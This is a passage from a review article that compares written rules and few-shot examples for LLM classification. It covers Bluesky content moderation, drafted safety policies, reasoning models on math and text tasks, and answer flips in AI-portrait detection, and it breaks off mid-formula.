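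The example prompt kept the one-sentence definitions but replaced everything else with ten posts for each of the nine labels and ten safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues chose the examples in three ways. Random examples are any ten posts with the label, prototypical examples are the ten closest to the average of all posts with that label, and contextual examples are the ten closest to the new post. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity of embeddings that cover a post's text and images.

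### Scores with the policy and with examples

Twelve general-purpose models, ten open and two commercial, were tested with the written policy. Two of the open models had context windows too small to hold enough examples, so only ten models were tested both ways. The table shows the results on random posts with the full policy and with prototypical examples. Its counts are calculated from the published precision, recall and F1, which are consistent only with a total of 24 unsafe posts.

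| Model | Prompt | Flagged | Unsafe posts found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Policy | 2.9% | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| | Examples | 3.0% | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Policy | 3.9% | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| | Examples | 7.1% | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Policy | 4.6% | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| | Examples | 7.8% | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's system | | 0.3% | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

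For Gemini, the two prompts differed by a single false alarm. With examples, Gemma 4 found six more unsafe posts but raised 26 more false alarms, and GPT-5.6 found seven more unsafe posts but raised 25 more false alarms, although F1 barely changed for either model. That trade might suit a platform that sends flagged posts to a human reviewer, but probably not one that deletes them automatically.

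Twenty-four unsafe posts are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. The near-moderated set contains over 300, so it gives better evidence. On that set, F1 was 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with examples for Gemini, 0.81 and 0.82 for Gemma 4, and 0.79 and 0.76 for GPT-5.6.

Other models did much worse with examples. Qwen3.5 matched Gemma 4's F1 of 0.52 with the policy, but it flagged 21.8% of the random posts when given prototypical examples. At that rate, its F1 could not exceed 0.20 even if it caught every unsafe post. Llama 4 Scout flagged 6.7% of the posts with the policy, for an F1 of 0.44, but 23.1% with the examples, which limits its F1 to 0.19.

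Part of this decline may come from the procedure. The open models could not handle all 100 examples in one prompt, so the researchers asked about sexual, graphic and hostile content in three separate prompts and flagged a post if any of the three answers did. A model that wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in each prompt would wrongly flag about 14% overall if its errors were independent. The policy needed only one prompt. Splitting the policy into three prompts as well would show how much the procedure contributed to the decline.

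The examples also made labelling slower and more expensive. Gemma 4 was about 6.5 times slower with prototypical examples than with the full policy. Labelling all four sets cost $113 instead of $41 with Gemini, and $2,001 instead of $63 with GPT-5.6.

### Why the most similar examples did worst

On average, the ten models wrongly flagged 17.2% of random posts with random examples, 13.6% with prototypical ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. With contextual examples, Llama 4 Scout flagged 49.2% of the random posts and Gemma 3 flagged 55.1%. Llama 4 even flagged 31% of the posts from verified organisations. Gemini was the exception and flagged less than 6% of random posts with all three kinds of examples.

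The label "rude" accounts for much of the increase. The ten models wrongly applied it 523 times with prototypical examples and 1,247 times with contextual ones. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that similar examples lead models to match surface features, such as a swear word or a pose in a photo, instead of judging the content.

Retrieving similar examples worked well for the customer questions, but there the program took the closest examples whatever their labels, so the labels were informative. Here, the prompt included ten posts from every label, however poor the match. Mishra and colleagues compared the two approaches on political texts. On the dataset with 49 classes, Mistral 7B scored 0.551 with the eight closest examples overall and 0.513 with the two closest from each class, although the second prompt had 98 examples.

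The safe examples probably made things worse, since they all came from verified organisations. For an ordinary user's angry post, the program can find ten very similar posts labelled "rude", but the closest safe example may be a press release. The researchers could have tested this explanation simply by adding ordinary posts that narrowly pass the rules, but they didn't. The unsafe examples weren't entirely reliable either, because they carried Bluesky's own labels, and the paper's annotators considered 16% of the moderated posts harmless.

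### One post under both methods

One of the moderated posts contains the phrase "Performative horseshit". Under the full policy, a model can reach a decision in a few steps. The definition of "rude" covers crude language without a constructive purpose, and the phrase is crude. But the detailed rules exempt crude language about a situation, object or experience, as long as it doesn't attack a person or group. The phrase appears to dismiss a performance of some kind and names nobody, so it is exempt. Gemma 4 and the human annotators all labeled the post safe.

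With prototypical examples, Gemma 4 called the same post unsafe. The prompt still defined "rude" but no longer contained the exemption, so the model had to infer the exemption. Typical rude posts tend to contain both swearing and an insult, while news outlets and universities rarely post either. Such examples fit the rules "swearing is rude" and "insulting people is rude" equally well.

Two invented examples would separate these rules:

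```
Post: This bus timetable is horseshit.
Label: safe

Post: You're full of horseshit, you idiot.
Label: rude
```

Prototypical selection is unlikely to find such a pair, because it picks examples near the middle of each class and the pair lies at the edge.

Gemma 4 called 27 of the moderated posts safe when given the policy but unsafe when given examples. The annotators judged 22 of these posts safe. In the other five, including a political post with slurs, the examples helped the model catch something it had missed with the policy.

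Some boundaries are almost impossible to infer from examples. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) print part of an advertising policy that bans images of well-known people who died in the last six months. Examples would show dead celebrities in both accepted and rejected adverts, but nothing would indicate that the date of death mattered, let alone that the limit was six months. The same policy bans images of catastrophes but allows coffins and funerals. Without the written rule, which states this directly, a reader would have to see an example of a permitted coffin to learn that coffins are allowed.

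*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) breaks platform policies down into parts such as what a post shows, the setting in which moderators review it, and purposes that change how another rule applies. A labelled example gives only the outcome and doesn't show which of these parts decided it.

### Whether models apply the same rule

Written rules also let researchers ask a model which rule it applied. Majumdar and colleagues had Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 quote the passages of the policy that supported their decisions on the moderated posts. The two models usually chose the same label, scoring 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement similar to kappa.

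When the two models chose the same label, they cited much the same rules overall. Ranking the rules by how often each model cited them gave a correlation of 0.82, which fell to 0.58 when the models chose different labels. Of the policy's 177 rules, 40% were never cited by either model. The correlations compare totals over many posts, so they can't show that both models cited the same rule for the same post. The models also gave their quotations after deciding, so the quotations may not reflect how they decided.

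Another post reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence against groups. Qwen3.5 labelled it safe and cited the permission for provocative political opinions. The policy contains both rules but doesn't specify which takes priority in this case.

Two of the paper's authors reviewed such disagreements and often disagreed about which model was right (a kappa of 0.27). For posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. As with the pupils' errors, some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. A platform could settle posts like this one by adding a rule or recording a precedent.

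### Drafted policies against six examples

Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model can write a moderation policy. Their system starts with a one-sentence definition of a category, such as harassment. A model searches the web for pages about it, extracts rules from them, removes duplicates and sorts the rules into sections. It then searches for whatever the draft doesn't cover, for three rounds in total. Two small models read the finished policy and judged whether texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset were safe.

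For comparison, the same models received only the one-sentence definition, or three safe and three unsafe examples drawn at random. The table gives F1 for each category.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B: definition | Six examples | Drafted policy | Qwen2.5 7B: definition | Six examples | Drafted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.916 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.927 | 0.949 |
| Hate | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.803 | 0.811 |
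| Violence | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.784 |
| Harassment | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.683 | 0.670 | 0.551 | 0.752 |
| Self-harm | 0.788 | 0.691 | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.779 | 0.860 |
| Average | 0.752 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.831 |

The examples did worse than a single sentence in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was sexual content with Llama, where all three prompts scored about the same, probably because such content is easy to recognise. The examples fell furthest behind on violence, harassment and self-harm. A text about violence may condemn it, report it or celebrate it, and three unsafe examples can't cover those distinctions.

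Wu and colleagues write that the drafted policy beat both alternatives in every category. Their figures contradict this for sexual content with Llama and for hate with Qwen, though the differences are small.

Six random examples are a weak baseline. The result is good evidence against putting a handful of arbitrary cases into a prompt, but we can infer little from it about carefully chosen examples or about the hundred that Majumdar and colleagues used.

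The drafted rules also vary in quality. One, taken from a student newspaper's report on sex offenders, associates sexual messages with fewer uses of "I" and "me", which a moderator could hardly apply.

Expert-written rules were better still when the category depended on a company's own standards. Wu and colleagues replaced single sections of an advertising policy with drafted ones and had GPT-4o judge the adverts. For misleading financial claims, the expert section gave an F1 of 0.833 and the drafted one 0.597, little better than the one-sentence definition (0.553). For exploitative images, the drafted section nearly matched the experts' (0.908 against 0.920). The web contains plenty of advice on shocking images but not a company's internal rules about financial disclaimers. Examples of accepted and rejected adverts might have conveyed some of those rules, but the experiment did not test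 this.

### When examples have the advantage

Rules help only if someone can write them. OpenAI, which publishes safety policies for other developers to use, counts defining harmful content among the biggest challenges those developers face. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a gap in the instructions for coding whether politicians claim credit in political texts. The instructions do not specify whether describing a good outcome that the speaker helped produce counts as a claim, so different models can interpret this case differently. A labelled example of the case would show the models what the researchers want.

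Communities also have norms that nobody has written down. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, predicted which comments moderators had removed from 97 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. ChatGPT's average F1 was 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A small model trained on each community's past removals reached 0.81. The gap was much wider in the fantasy football community, where ChatGPT scored 0.32 without the rules and 0.48 with them, while the trained model scored 0.82.

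This shows that past decisions contain information that the official rules lack. It doesn't show that a prompt can convey that information, because the trained models typically learned from about 18,000 comments each. The two ChatGPT prompts also contained different questions, one about whether moderators would delete the comment and the other about whether the rules prohibited it.

Models trained on past moderation decisions can also learn the wrong patterns. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator. Of 60 trained models, 16 flagged all 50 comments, apparently because moderators had so often removed comments that mentioned them.

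In *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), retrieved examples helped a prompted model sort posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk, which often depend on sarcasm or implied hostility. A Qwen model found an average of 50% of the posts at each level with the policy alone, and 65% with similar cases from a library of 40,000. This contradicts the Bluesky result for contextual examples. The size of the library may be one reason, and another may be that the library's safe cases came from the same platform and dealt with the same subject as the posts to be judged.

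### Changing the rules

A written policy is easy to revise. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents this as the main advantage of a model that reads the developer's policy along with each text. But some models follow a new policy poorly. Llama Guard 4, trained on a fixed list of harms, reached an F1 of only 0.24 on the random Bluesky posts when given Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model from the same family, reached 0.44.

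Outdated examples, which overrode new definitions in the political texts, also reduced accuracy in moderation. Lu and colleagues introduced exemptions that changed the correct label for a fifth of their posts, such as one for posts that describe one person truthfully without generalising about men or women. When the examples kept their old labels, the prompted model's average recall fell from 65% to 54%. This was still higher than the 46% it reached with the policy and no examples, so outdated examples may be better than none.

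Lu and colleagues' own system, CaseLaw, had a recall of 84% before the change and 83% after it, because moderators had updated the labels in its library. CaseLaw decides by a vote among the 16 most similar cases, not by prompting a language model. It counts a case only if the new post is similar enough to meet the threshold set for that case. They did not test an ordinary prompt with updated examples, so the benefit of relabelling alone is unknown.

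*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that communities work out their norms by discussing difficult cases, and that volunteers who stop judging posts lose the knowledge that makes those discussions useful. It concludes that models should only assist human decisions. The paper criticizes the use of written policies in prompts, but a library of old decisions has the same weakness, since it also records what a community thought in the past.

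### Using rules and examples together

Majumdar and colleagues never put the full policy and the examples in the same prompt, so their results can't show whether using both works better than using either alone. When Mishra and colleagues added full definitions to retrieved examples for their political texts, F1 changed by between −4.6 and +0.1 points. Similar political texts usually have the same label, so a definition adds little. Moderation is different when an exemption gives similar-looking posts different labels, as with the two invented posts about horseshit.

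Examples can also be used to write rules. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), coders compared high-rated and low-rated comments in online health communities and wrote down the norms that seemed to explain the ratings. Moderators can read, discuss and correct a list of norms more easily than a hundred labelled posts.

A sensible prompt for a platform might therefore contain the written rules and, for each exemption that models get wrong, one post that narrowly qualifies and one that narrowly fails. These pairs would add far less text to the prompt than ten examples per label. They would also give moderators a short list to check whenever a rule changes.

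## Examples for models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2025 DeepSeek advised users not to give examples to its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek published no figures to support the advice, and most of the later evidence comes from mathematics problems and from models without this kind of training. A 2026 test on classification found that four examples usually helped, slightly with a strong model and often a great deal with a small one.

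### Examples with worked reasoning

Most of the examples in the earlier experiments contained only an input and a label. An example can also show the reasoning that connects them, as in this invented case:

```
Label only

Post: Great, my train is cancelled again.
Label: ironic

With worked reasoning

Post: Great, my train is cancelled again.
Reasoning: The writer calls a cancelled train great. Few people
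would mean that, so the praise is not literal.
Label: ironic
```

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, using worked examples to get a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce similar reasoning without any examples. A reasoning model needs neither the examples nor that sentence to reason before it answers.

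Worked examples take up much more of the prompt. For the geometry problems that Chung and colleagues used, a worked solution is about 30 times as long as a BANKING77 example.

### Four examples on five classification tasks

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared direct answering with six ways of making a model reason first. They tested nine models on AG News, TREC questions, film reviews, and two sets of tweets, one for irony and one for sarcasm. TREC sorts questions into six classes by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. The film reviews and each set of tweets have two classes.

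The main tests used no examples. In an additional test, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 8B received four examples and either answered directly or were told to think step by step. The table shows macro F1 in percent, first without examples and then with four.

| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3 8B, direct | Qwen3 8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 87.9 → 88.5 | 86.7 → 88.1 | 78.3 → 86.0 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
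| Question types | 92.6 → 93.4 | 92.3 → 93.4 | 81.8 → 78.3 | 76.0 → 85.9 |
| Film reviews | 95.3 → 96.0 | 95.3 → 96.2 | 92.9 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| Irony | 85.9 → 86.7 | 86.0 → 89.2 | 44.0 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 78.2 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0 → 76.0 | 75.3 → 78.2 | 32.0 → 42.3 | 53.0 → 63.1 |

Guo and colleagues mostly describe these changes as relative percentages, which can make them look larger than they are. For example, Qwen3's direct score on irony rose by 16.6 points, a relative gain of 38%. They report that GPT-5.2 gained 1% to 3% in most cases, and its gains ranged from 0.8% to 3.9%, or 0.7 to 3.2 points. Qwen3 gained more than 10% in five of its ten comparisons and more than 10 points in four.

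The examples lowered Qwen3's score only once, by 3.5 points (4.3%), when it classified question types without reasoning first. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model followed the examples too closely. Four examples also can't show all six labels. Reasoning may have helped Qwen3 consider the missing labels, since the examples raised its step-by-step score on the same task by 10 points. But part of that gain only made up for an earlier drop, since the step-by-step instruction had lowered its score by 6 points when there were no examples.

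Despite the large gains on sarcasm, Qwen3 did worse than a coin toss when it answered directly, with an accuracy of 32% without examples and 44% with four. It probably called far too many ordinary tweets sarcastic, and the examples corrected some of this label bias. A count of its answers would show whether it also got better at recognising sarcasm.

The paper's few-shot analysis doesn't describe the four examples, so it is unclear how Guo and colleagues chose them and whether the step-by-step prompts contained worked reasoning or only labels. Each accuracy with examples corresponds to a whole number of correct answers in one pass through the test set, so each probably comes from a single run. On question-type classification with direct answers, GPT-5.2 got three more questions right out of 500 when given examples. Still, it improved in all ten comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with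 a general rule that examples harm strong models.

### Whether reasoning improved classification

When the prompt contained no examples, thinking step by step changed GPT-5.2's macro F1 by only −1.2 to +0.3 points. Other models' scores changed more, in both directions. Qwen3 8B gained more than 20 points on irony and on sarcasm, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 to 11 points on irony, sarcasm and question types. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost 5 points on irony.

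Longer reasoning helped some of the large models with sarcasm. With a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 512, GPT-5.2's score rose from 75.0 to 79.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 53.7 to 64.0. A more elaborate method, in which the model explores several branches of reasoning and picks the best, did badly on simple tasks. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0.

In one error from the paper, reasoning led a model away from the expected label. The question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" has the reference label "Human", which the model chose when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it chose "Description". That answer is defensible, because anyone who asks this question already has the name and wants to know something about the person. The annotators followed a different convention, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone.

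Averaged over the five tasks, long reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 1.7 points but used 3.7 times as many tokens as direct answering. On news topics, Qwen3 8B scored higher with four examples and a direct answer (86.0) than with step-by-step reasoning and no examples (83.9).

These results apply only partly to reasoning models. Guo and colleagues compared prompts and don't say whether the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 was on when the models answered "directly".

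### DeepSeek's advice against examples

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. On mathematics and programming problems, the training rewarded correct final answers without prescribing how the model should reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists sensitivity to prompts among the model's limitations and reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". The paper recommends describing the problem and the output format without giving examples.

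The report gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't specify the tasks, the number of examples, or whether the examples contained reasoning. Its results table includes a three-shot score of 92.2 for R1 on the reading test DROP, but there is no zero-shot score to compare it with.

The same list includes R1's weakness at producing structured output. If examples made its answers harder for a scoring program to read, some of the decline could have come from parse failures. DeepSeek may have had good evidence for its advice, but it published only an observation about one model from January 2025, and that observation may not apply to classification or to later models.

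### Two tests on mathematics problems

Two later papers also favour prompts without examples. Both tested instruction-tuned models on mathematics, and neither included a reasoning model like R1.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,319 school math problems from GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. The models included Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion, and two sizes of Gemma 2. All prompts included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

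Cheng and colleagues first found a scoring error. A widely used evaluation program took the last number in the output as the answer to a GSM8K problem, even if the model had boxed a different number. This made prompts without examples look worse than prompts with eight examples. Once they corrected the program, the prompt without examples did best.

They then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples and scored all the outputs with the corrected program. For the stronger models, the examples mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B, still clearly benefited, probably because they could not produce good intermediate steps without examples.

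Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or the large model Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the standard examples but seldom beat the prompt without examples. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" hardly changed the accuracy of the larger models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

Their own error counts contradict this. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without eight examples, but it made different mistakes. It got 91 problems wrong both times, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The examples changed many answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

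In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared examples from the GSM8K dataset with solutions that the model had written itself, keeping only those that reached the right answer. They tested three models from 2024, including Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics. They drew one to sixteen examples at random and averaged the results over ten draws. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, for each kind of example.

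| Model | No examples | No examples, "step by step" | Dataset solutions | Own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Using dataset solutions as examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. For Qwen, the paper's results table includes a score of 87.6% with dataset solutions, one point below the score without examples. The paper's text nevertheless describes a clear loss of five points, because it gives Qwen's highest score with dataset solutions as 83.4%. Llama gained 13 points from dataset solutions but slightly more from the single sentence "Let's think step by step", which suggests that the examples helped mainly by making it write out its reasoning.

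Pushkin and colleagues think that dataset examples distract a model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style and format. Mathstral's results support this. When the examples were solutions it had written itself without the "step by step" sentence, it reached 83.6%, about the same as with no examples. The loss therefore came from the kind of solution in the prompt rather than from the presence of examples.

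Parse failures could have hidden these results. With one dataset example, a program that looked for the dataset's answer format scored Qwen at 3.0%, because it could not read 96.5% of the outputs. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers prompted the model to restate its final answer as a single number. With sixteen examples, the two methods gave 81.1% and 84.5%. A researcher using only the first method would have reported a large benefit from adding examples, although the solutions had become slightly worse.

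### Up to 128 worked solutions

Chung and colleagues gave models 16 to 128 worked solutions. They report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B and two Qwen3 models improved at mathematics as the number of solutions grew. Results for models without reasoning training were unstable, and even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes lost accuracy.

This doesn't directly contradict DeepSeek's advice, because the comparison starts at 16 examples. R1 could do better with 128 examples than with 16 and still do best with none.

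The improvement was also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3 14B and GPT-5.2, with the dataset's solutions in their original order. The detective questions are about the plots of novels.

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
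| Qwen3 14B, detective questions | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, detective questions | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

GPT-5.2 improved steadily on the detective questions, where Qwen3 got worse. On geometry, GPT-5.2 stayed level, while Qwen3 improved only at the last step.

To test whether the models used the solutions in the geometry examples, Chung and colleagues replaced every solution with the one from the first example and kept the questions and final answers unchanged. With 128 examples, this lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the models learn procedures from the examples. But going from 16 to 128 examples still raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 8.1 points with the repeated solution,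 compared with 9.4 points with the original solutions. Most of Qwen3 8B's gain must have come from something other than the worked steps, such as the questions, the final answers or the length of the prompt.

With 128 examples, switching off Qwen3 14B's built-in reasoning lowered its geometry score from 73.1% to 65.8%. This shows that reasoning helps with geometry. To show that it also makes the examples more useful, the researchers would have needed to run the same comparison with few examples or none.

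As in the tests by Pushkin and colleagues, a model's own solutions usually worked better as examples than the dataset's. With 128 number theory examples, Qwen3 14B reached 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with the dataset's, averaged over five orderings of the examples. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning training, did better on geometry with its own solutions than with the dataset's, even when its own had the wrong final answer (35.6% against 23.6% with 16 examples). Solutions from the stronger Qwen3 14B helped Qwen3 8B more than its own did with 16 or 32 examples, but less with 64 or 128.

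Chung and colleagues also looked for a better order. They turned each example, including its solution, into an embedding e_i and measured how sharply the sequence changes direction at each example:

```
angle_i = angle between (e_i - e_(i-1)) and (e_(i+1) - e_i)
```

A low sum of these angles means that the topic and method change gradually, as in a textbook. A program can't try every order of 128 examples, so the method searches for a short path that avoids long jumps and sharp turns. The new order raised accuracy over the original in 18 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in five. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples. With 128 examples, the gain on that task was only 0.2 points.

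### Why mathematics is a poor guide to classification

When a model classifies questions to a bank, it can often copy the label of a similar example. On geometry, number theory and the detective questions, however, Chung and colleagues found that the most similar examples did worse than either the least similar ones or an unselected set. One test problem was about a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The program retrieved a problem that also had several right-angled triangles, but the solution to that problem relied on angles of 60 degrees and was useless for the new one.

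The two tasks also differ in what a capable model needs to be told. It has probably learned a method for solving school mathematics problems in training, and any valid method leads to the same answer. To classify text, it may need to know a decision that somebody made, for instance that "Shelly?" counts as a way of keeping a class together, which it cannot work out by reasoning. Examples of teachers' talk moves did not consistently harm the performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3, which are also reasoning models, whereas DeepSeek reported that examples consistently harmed R1's.

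Worked reasoning could make a classification example more informative by showing which feature decided the label. In the invented pair of moderation posts about horseshit, one added sentence could state that only the second post attacks a person. But the mathematics results suggest that reasoning in an unfamiliar style can distract a model, and a model that writes its own explanation for a label may invent a reason that the annotators never had. A useful experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give a reasoning model the same borderline cases with labels only, with the annotators' reasons, and with the model's own reasons.

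### What developers recommend

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises developers to try a prompt without examples first and add a few if needed. It says reasoning models often do well without examples, but that they may help when the output requirements are more complex. It also advises matching the examples very closely to the instructions, because discrepancies may produce poor results, as Mishra and colleagues also found. The guide gives no test results to support this advice.

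OpenAI wrote the guide for models such as o3 and o4-mini and now lists it under "Legacy APIs". OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a more general guide, still distinguishes reasoning models from "GPT models", which it says benefit from more explicit instructions. But reasoning has increasingly become a setting within one model. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 tells developers to choose the amount of reasoning deliberately, and developers using GPT-6 Astra can change it mid-conversation. Advice that depends on the type of model is hard to apply when the same model can reason a lot or very little.

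Anthropic recommends a few well-crafted examples, and Google recommends combining examples with clear instructions, so the companies differ mainly in where they would have a user start. For a classifier, starting without examples is reasonable if the labels are self-explanatory. If the labels depend on conventions that the instructions don't spell out, it makes sense to include a few borderline cases from the start. In either case, the test should use the same reasoning setting as the finished system, because that setting can change whether examples help. With four examples, Qwen3 8B lost 3.5 points when it answered directly and gained 10 when it reasoned first.

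## Real or generated portraits: how often new examples change the answer

Two runs of a classifier can reach the same accuracy and still disagree about many items. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in 19 models that accept images, in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. Each model judged 198 portraits six times, with a different set of four labelled examples each time. On average, the models changed their answer at least once for 25.7% of the portraits. The new examples caused some of these changes, but some models also changed many answers when given the same prompt again.

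The task is visual and has only two classes, "REAL" and "AI", so the 25.7% figure may not hold for text or for long lists of labels, where a model has more wrong answers to switch between. But the method is the same as in the text experiments, with a few labelled examples and a fixed list of answers. Every set of examples contained two real and two AI-made portraits, so an uneven mix of labels can't explain the changes.

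### Six sets of examples

The researchers started with photographs of 70 people. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had each produced an imitation of every photograph, which made 210 portraits. For each run, the researchers used portraits of four people as examples and removed all three portraits of each of those people from the test, leaving 198 to judge. They picked the first set of examples by hand and drew the other five at random. They tested 14 models in June 2026 and five newer ones in July.

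In an earlier study, 1,667 adults did the same task and got 85% right on average, while those in their twenties averaged 88.5%. With the hand-picked examples, GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, the highest of the models.

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes at least once over a series of runs. Over the six runs, it was 11.4% for Claude Fable 5, the most consistent model, and 36.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A few items count as changed only because one run produced no valid label. Counting only switches between "REAL" and "AI" lowers the average flip rate from 25.7% to 24.7%.

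Accuracy also varied across the five random sets. GPT-5.5 scored between 72.3%, about the same as people in their fifties, and 89.0%, slightly above people in their twenties. GPT-5.4 ranged from 64.0% to 82.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but dropped to 84.5% with one set. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest with the hand-picked set, at 88.6%, compared with an average of 91.9% for the random sets. A single run could have given any score in these ranges, and Dwivedi and Soni used a single run for each number of news examples.

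Part of the variation comes from the portraits, because each run left out a different four people. Two runs can differ in at most 12 of the 198 portraits. Even if a model got all 12 wrong in one run and all their replacements right in the other, its balanced accuracy would change by only about six points, compared with the 18 points between GPT-5.4's best and worst runs. The flip rate avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same portrait.

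### How accuracy can hide changed answers

In this invented case, a model judges ten portraits with two sets of examples:

| Portrait | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | real | real | real | real | real | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Examples A | real | real | real | real | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | real |
| Examples B | AI | real | real | real | real | real | AI | AI | AI | AI |

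The model gets eight portraits right with either set of examples, so its accuracy is 80% both times. But it changes its answer for portraits 1, 5, 6 and 10, which is a flip rate of 40%. Macro F1 would not show these changes either, since the model makes one mistake in each class both times.

Between any two runs, the arithmetic is:

```
change in accuracy = (wrong to right) - (right to wrong)
flip rate          = (wrong to right) + (right to wrong)
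                     + (wrong to a different wrong answer)
```

With two classes, the last term is zero. Accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate, but the flip rate can be high even when accuracy doesn't change.

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 Flash came close to this in the portrait study. Their balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points over the random sets, although their flip rates were 29% and 32%. When the researchers reran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning set to the maximum, 13 answers changed, but the model got only three more portraits right.

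Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, described such flips in models compressed to save memory. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared published results of compressed and original models in 1,707 cases. The two accuracies were identical in 145 cases, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, which also has 198 items, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

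As with the personality ratings, consistent answers can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flip rate of 14.8%, well below average, but its balanced accuracy with the hand-picked examples was only 64.0%. It called 87% of the portraits AI-made, and giving the same answer most of the time can keep the flip rate low even when many answers are wrong.

### Changes without new examples

The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token instead of picking at random among likely ones. Repeating a prompt should then give the same answer, but answers from hosted models can still vary.

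To measure run-to-run noise, Kim and colleagues sent the first prompt again, unchanged, to four of the June models. The table compares this noise with the average effect of switching from the first set of examples to one of the others. Both columns show differences between two runs.

| Model | Answers changed with new examples | Answers changed with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
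| Qwen3-VL 235B | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.4% | 11.6% |

New examples clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL. The two OpenAI models changed almost as many answers without new examples as with them, so better examples would probably do little to make them consistent.

The flip rate over six runs is harder to divide between the two causes, because noise has more chances to change an answer. Suppose a model gives its less common answer to a portrait with probability p, independently in each run:

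```
P(two runs differ)                     = 2p(1 - p)
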